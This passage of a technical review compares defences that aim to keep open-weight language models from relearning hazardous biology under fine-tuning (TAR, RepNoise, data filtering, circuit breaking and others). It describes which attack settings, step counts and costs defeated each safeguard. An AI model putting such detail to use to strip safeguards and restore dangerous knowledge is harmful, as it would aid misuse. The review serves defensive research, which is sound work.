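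With the seeds corrected, Tamirisa and colleagues ran a 1,000-step attack five times. The attacker's loss stayed high for 500 steps in every run and varied after that. They stress that 500 steps is still far more than the 64 used in training. They now average each of the 26 attacks over three seeds.

This answers the objection about data order at 500 steps, but not the one about settings, because the 26 attacks don't include the gentler schedule that Qi and colleagues found most dependable. Qi and colleagues ran that schedule for 1,000 steps, so their results don't show whether TAR would have failed by step 500. The evidence supports a claim that TAR holds for about 500 steps against the kinds of attack its developers tested, but it doesn't support any particular number against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

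### Lost knowledge or a damaged model

TAR reduces a model's general abilities more than the fall in MMLU suggests. Qi and colleagues tested both released versions on a wider set of benchmarks before any attack.

| Test | No safeguard | TAR, first release | TAR, corrected release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
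| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests answered) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |

MMLU can be scored by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to four letters. The other tests require the model to write text, and TAR models often wrote nonsense. The corrected version garbled its answers even to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?", and did so more than the first release. Both versions also answered harmful requests on other subjects more often than the original model did, perhaps because the training had weakened that model's tendency to refuse.

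This matters for the 500-step result because a damaged model also fails WMDP-Bio. In one experiment, Tamirisa and colleagues skipped the initial safeguard and ran only the second phase. The model scored 47.3% on WMDP-Bio before attack and 35.5% after. Most of those attacks trained the model on biology text, so the drop probably comes from damage to the model. Tamirisa and colleagues also report that when TAR keeps WMDP-Bio accuracy low, general accuracy after the attack is low too. They consider this acceptable because they see keeping the model useful as the attacker's problem. TAR does succeed as a defence if every attack leaves the model useless, but that is different from removing knowledge, and the defence fails once an attacker finds settings that don't ruin the model.

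Ordinary fine-tuning can still work despite the damage. Tamirisa and colleagues trained the biology version on economics texts at a low learning rate, and its accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP-Bio score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But they warn that a harmless user whose data happens to contain forget-set material could end up with a poor model.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, built a measure that penalises this kind of damage. They test a model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack and compute

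$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\times\text{Capability}(t)\,dt$$

where $t$ is the fine-tuning step, safety is the error rate on WMDP-Bio, and capability is average accuracy on three general tests. TRI stands for tamper resistance integral. The scores they report are all below 1, so they have presumably divided by the length of the run. Because the formula multiplies the two quantities at each step, a model can't earn a high score by being safe at one point and capable at another.

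TAR came last of eleven models, whether its score is 0.145, as in the paper's table, or 0.161, as in the text. The undefended Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 0.316.

TAR's average safety over the run was 0.917, meaning it answered only about 8% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, far fewer than it would by guessing. Its average capability was 0.144, also lower than guessing would give on most four-choice questions. Most likely, the model often failed to give a valid answer, and the scoring counted this as safety. These attacks, with eight examples per step and 4,000 in all, were lighter than those in the TAR paper.

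The TRI does not separate tamper resistance from general ability. A model that never had a safeguard would score $0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.32$ if it got 60% on WMDP-Bio and 80% on the general tests. The top-ranked model, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini at 0.358, has no added tamper defence. TAR's last place is therefore good evidence that it damages the model, but the ranking gives little evidence of how many steps of fine-tuning any of the eleven models can withstand. Each score is also based on only 100 questions per test.

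Hossain and colleagues found a similar loss of capability in their tests of refusals. After the worst attack, the undefended model's harmfulness score reached 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, and TAR lowered the score by 0.12. Before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while the undefended model scored 45%. About 8 points of that gap came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers.

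They also applied TAR to three models themselves. It lowered the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. TAR also did little to protect refusal in Tamirisa and colleagues' own tests, where 63.9% of attempts to obtain harmful answers succeeded after fine-tuning, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training.

TAR did better when Hossain and colleagues weakened the attack to at most 64 steps, with harmful examples making up 2% of the data. Tuning TAR's settings then lowered the harmfulness score on Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. TAR may therefore help somewhat against careless or accidental tampering, though a full-strength attack still succeeded.

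### RepNoise and the search for flatter ground

TAR is not the only defence that is sensitive to random seeds. Qi and colleagues also tested RepNoise, which aims to preserve refusals by pushing a model's activations on harmful questions and answers towards random noise. Its developers had reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples (2,500 steps of four examples each). Their code always presented the data in the same order.

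Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst run made the protected model almost as harmful as the same attack made an unprotected one. Fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples also restored much of the harmful behaviour, so the noise had probably hidden it rather than removed it.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, try to make resistance depend less on luck by shaping the loss surface around the released weights. Earlier work had aimed for a surface that curves steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others. The ratio between the largest and smallest curvature is the *condition number*, $\kappa$. For a simple bowl-shaped loss and a suitable learning rate, the squared distance to the attacker's goal after $t$ steps is at most

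$$\left(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{t}$$

times what it was at the start. With $\kappa = 1{,}000$, this bound takes about 693 steps to halve. But it is only an upper limit on the remaining distance, and a real attack may get there much faster.

Their method, BECON, therefore also flattens the loss surface where the attacker starts. A small step of length $\rho$ in the attacker's best direction lowers the harmful loss by about $\rho\,\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_H\rVert$, where $\nabla\mathcal{L}_H$ is the gradient of that loss, so the step achieves little when the gradient is small. This is nearly the opposite of the released TAR model, whose first gradients were so large that attackers got around the defence by taking small early steps.

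Nguyen and colleagues report that BECON resists harmful fine-tuning and relearning while largely preserving general ability. Their theory assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which large language models do not have, so the case for BECON depends on experiments. Those experiments need to cover the same variety of seeds, schedules and training programs that exposed weaknesses in TAR and RepNoise.

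## How long data filtering holds in "Deep Ignorance"

RMU and TAR both work on a model that already has the knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed documents on dangerous biology before training, so that an attacker would have to teach the model the subject rather than uncover it. Their filtered models still scored well below an unfiltered one after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, twenty times the 500 steps that TAR's developers now claim. But 10,000 steps takes little compute, and in later studies, which measured recovery differently, filtered models caught up after between a hundred thousand and about a billion tokens.

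### How the filter works

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion had a larger share of scientific papers and instructions. The filter starts with a list of 6,178 keywords that Llama 3.3 70B extracted from about 15,000 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. Documents pass if they contain fewer than two of these terms, and about 91% did. A small classifier can then screen the flagged documents and let the harmless ones through.

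The "strong" filter skips the classifier and discards everything the keywords flag. It removed 8.4% of documents from the web text and 9.4% from the final mix. The "weak" filter treats the web text the same way but uses the classifier on the final mix, where it removed 5.0%. On a test set with varied web documents, the keywords caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of what they flagged was harmless. Running both stages over all the text took 0.83% as much compute as training one model.

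The table gives scores before any attack. The general average covers MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

| Model | Robust questions | Cloze questions | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.2% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 34.7% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 33.9% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering did little harm to general ability, and it lowered scores on the cloze questions, where the model doesn't see the choices, to about the level of guessing. The 34% on the robust questions may not reflect leftover knowledge, because Llama 3.3 70B gets about the same score from the answer choices alone. It got 696 questions in the full set right that way, and subtracting the 405 that the robust subset leaves out gives 291 of the remaining 868, or 34%.

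O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the filtered models scored lower only because they had less practice with multiple-choice tests. They fine-tuned the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, with the restricted biology removed. Both models improved by about 2 points on the robust questions, so the gap between them stayed the same.

The filter's keywords came from the same collection of papers that the question writers had used. A filter used in practice might lack this advantage, because its developer may not have thousands of expert-chosen papers that match what an attacker wants to know.

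### The 10,000-step attack

The attack made two passes through that same collection, about 305 million tokens in total. O'Brien and colleagues ran it four times on each model, twice changing all the weights and twice using low-rank adaptation. Scores rose, but "Deep Ignorance" reports that they stayed well below the unfiltered model's.

The paper plots these results as curves and doesn't give their final values. The full gap is only about 9 points on the robust questions and 10 to 12 on the cloze questions, and each score has a sampling error of roughly 1.5 points. The test can show that the filtered models didn't catch up, but it can only roughly measure how much of the gap they closed.

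The published runs are unlikely to be the strongest possible attacks. The curves average the four runs, which all used the same learning rate, whereas an attacker would keep the best one. In a side experiment on models with an extra defence, O'Brien and colleagues found that raising the learning rate gradually at the start made attacks slightly more successful. A gentler schedule had also been the most reliable way to break TAR. Filtering doesn't depend on disrupting the first steps of fine-tuning, so a better schedule would probably speed up learning without making the defence collapse suddenly.

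O'Brien and colleagues report that the attack took 17 hours on two GPUs. That is 34 GPU-hours, or 0.22% of the roughly 15,600 needed to train one model. Each token should take about the same amount of work in the attack as in training, but 0.22% is nearly four times the attack's 0.06% share of the training tokens, so the 17 hours probably cover all four runs. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, interpret the figure the same way and put the price of one run at about $50.

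They also say that 10,000 steps are enough to recover the lost performance, and conclude that an attacker could reverse the safeguard for under $100. O'Brien and colleagues' results don't support this, because the $50 run did not close the performance gap. However, a run ten times as long would cost only about $500.

### Comparison with circuit breaking

O'Brien and colleagues applied two other defences to the unfiltered model for comparison. *Circuit breaking*, which resembles RMU, trains small additions to several layers so that activations on harmful text point at right angles to their original direction, while activations on harmless text stay the same. *Latent adversarial training* uses a simulated attacker that alters the model's activations during training to bring out the unwanted answers, and trains the model to withhold them anyway. TAR is similar, but its simulated attacker changes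 the weights.

Before any attack, circuit breaking did better than filtering on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on cloze questions. Under fine-tuning on the restricted subject, filtering was more than ten times as durable, according to O'Brien and colleagues. Adding latent adversarial training to circuit breaking made little difference overall.

Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly defeated circuit breaking, with or without latent adversarial training, but didn't change the filtered models' scores. Circuit breaking, like RMU, had left the knowledge in the weights, while the filtered models apparently had little to recover. This is stronger evidence that filtering kept the knowledge out than the 10,000-step result, because it doesn't depend on how fast a model learns.

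O'Brien and colleagues did not directly compare filtering with TAR. They left TAR out because training it takes a lot of compute and easily goes wrong, and because others had already found that it damaged models.

Combining filtering with circuit breaking helped against prompts containing worked examples and against direct manipulation of activations, but added little or nothing against fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues also tried training filtered models on AI-written documents full of false biology. This slowed relearning slightly on multiple-choice questions but often raised the models' scores on other tests. The researchers suspect that even false text made the models more familiar with biological concepts, which helped them exploit shortcuts in the questions.

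### Budgets in earlier tests

To show that their attack was unusually long, O'Brien and colleagues compiled the largest fine-tuning runs from ten earlier papers that tried to restore biological knowledge in models with at least a billion parameters. The table below gives six of them. The last column multiplies steps by batch size. It is an upper limit because the largest batch and the longest run may come from different experiments.

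| Study | Distinct examples | Largest batch | Most steps | Examples processed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 15 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Qian and colleagues | 735 | 4 | 1,470 | 5,880 |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 | 4 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
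| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

The other four papers used between 15 and 398 steps. The table lists the length of each run, so it gives 3,000 steps for Łucki and colleagues, although a run of 15 steps had undone most of RMU's effect.

At least one entry, the 1,570 steps for Deeb and Roger, looks wrong. Their 628 facts, in batches of four, take 157 steps per pass, so 1,570 steps would be ten passes. Their main experiments made six passes, or 942 steps.

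O'Brien and colleagues ran ten times as many steps as Qi and colleagues but processed only 2.5 times as many examples. Their 80,000 distinct examples are passages from 24,453 papers. The comparison leaves out OpenAI's fine-tuning tests of its open-weight gpt-oss models, for which the company published no step counts.

### What filtering doesn't prevent

A filtered model can still use dangerous information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on abstracts from the restricted papers, then tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. Filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using it, but after fine-tuning, no defence or combination of defences held up on the same test.

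O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves, which limits how much the model adds. This argument is fair for questions that a single abstract answers. It is weaker if a model can combine many papers into a workable plan, and the test didn't measure whether it can.

Filtering also did little against harmful tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models trained by other researchers, one of them on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. They fine-tuned both for 1,218 steps on 3,900 harmful requests with answers. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to this than the unfiltered one, and was more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers. Their explanation is that detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, which a filter can remove, whereas a model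 needs no particular facts to be abusive or comply with a harmful request.

The 6.9-billion-parameter models are weak for their size, because O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until the unfiltered one passed 50% on WMDP-Bio. A more capable model might infer more from the text a filter leaves in, or learn faster from an attacker's data. But it would also have more to relearn to match an unfiltered model of the same quality.

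### Later measurements of relearning

Several later studies used smaller models but kept fine-tuning until the filtered model matched an unfiltered one, so they measured how much fine-tuning an attacker needs. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model on Wikipedia without its biology articles. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical pages from a collection of educational web text. Maiwald and colleagues left viral proteins out of the training data for protein language models, which learn to predict missing amino acids in protein sequences.

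| Study | Largest model | Subject removed | Fine-tuning tokens to match the unfiltered model | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Dangerous biology | More than 305 million | More than 0.06% |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | 85 to 92 million | 2.3% to 2.5% |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medicine | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
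| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Up to 1.4 billion | Up to 0.4% |

Both Shilov et al. and Glarou and Jaggi measured a language model's loss on unseen text about the removed subject, but their results differ by a factor of almost a thousand. The choice of text probably explains much of the difference. Shilov et al. tested on Wikipedia biology articles, and their unfiltered model had trained on other such articles. To match that model, the filtered models needed nearly two-thirds as many biology tokens as the whole corpus contained.

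Glarou and Jaggi pretrained on web pages but fine-tuned and tested on papers from PubMed, a medical database. Their unfiltered model had seen plenty of medicine but probably less text written like research papers. A filtered model that picks up this style in its first few batches could match the unfiltered model's loss while still knowing less medicine. If so, 0.10 million tokens is a poor guide to how fast a filtered model learns facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested specific facts, which may be why their filtered models hadn't caught up after 305 million tokens.

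Filtering's advantage over RMU varies as well. Shilov and colleagues needed 50 steps to undo RMU and 325 to 350 to undo filtering. In the largest model that Rathi and Radford trained, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. They had more success replacing individual medical tokens with a placeholder, which also catches medical passages inside otherwise harmless documents. Undoing that took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU.

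It is also unclear whether filtering becomes more durable as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models need more. But undoing the filtering in their largest model cost only $47 to $79. The viral sequences it required are also public, so suitable data was much easier to find than it may be for dangerous laboratory methods.

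### Alternatives to filtering

*Gradient routing* lets a model learn the restricted subject but confines that knowledge to weights the developer can delete. In Shilov and colleagues' version, biology articles update only one attention head and 64 other units in each layer. The rest of the model learns to work without these parts, and the developer sets them to zero after training. Fine-tuning took 350 steps to undo the deletion, the same as for a strict filter that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

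The method's main benefit over filtering is that it tolerates labelling mistakes, because biology text that the classifier misses still tends to update the dedicated weights. It needs about 5% more compute to reach the same general ability. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) takes a related approach in models of up to 5 billion parameters. A developer can keep the complete model for trusted users and release the reduced one.

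*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into removable "experts", which are sub-networks that a model uses only for some inputs. When the researchers put the experts back before fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary text and removed them again afterwards, little of the knowledge returned. When they fine-tuned the model without the experts, as someone who had downloaded the stripped model would have to, its biology score ended 9.6 to 20.2 points higher. The method is useful for a developer who wants to keep training a model, but it doesn't defend against tampering.

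Glarou and Jaggi combine filtering with active suppression. After every 50 steps of normal pretraining, they take one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the medical text they removed. At 1.03 billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens to match the unfiltered model's loss, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. With filtering plus RMU, the attacker needed only 0.15 million. The advantage of suppression grew with model size, from about 3 times at 113 million parameters. By the end of a longer attack, however, the suppressed model was no better protected on medical questions than a token-filtered one.

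A developer with an existing model can also use *distillation*, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs. If the teacher is an unlearned model that no longer shows the knowledge, a student starting from random weights doesn't inherit any knowledge still hidden in the teacher's weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reduces the computing needed by starting the student from a damaged copy of the teacher. More damage makes relearning slower but takes more computing to repair. Light damage helped when the unlearned skill was Korean, but arithmetic needed much more. O'Brien and colleagues note that these experiments used models of at most 500 million parameters and attacks of at most 500 steps, so they don't show whether distillation would last as long as filtering did in the 10,000-step test.
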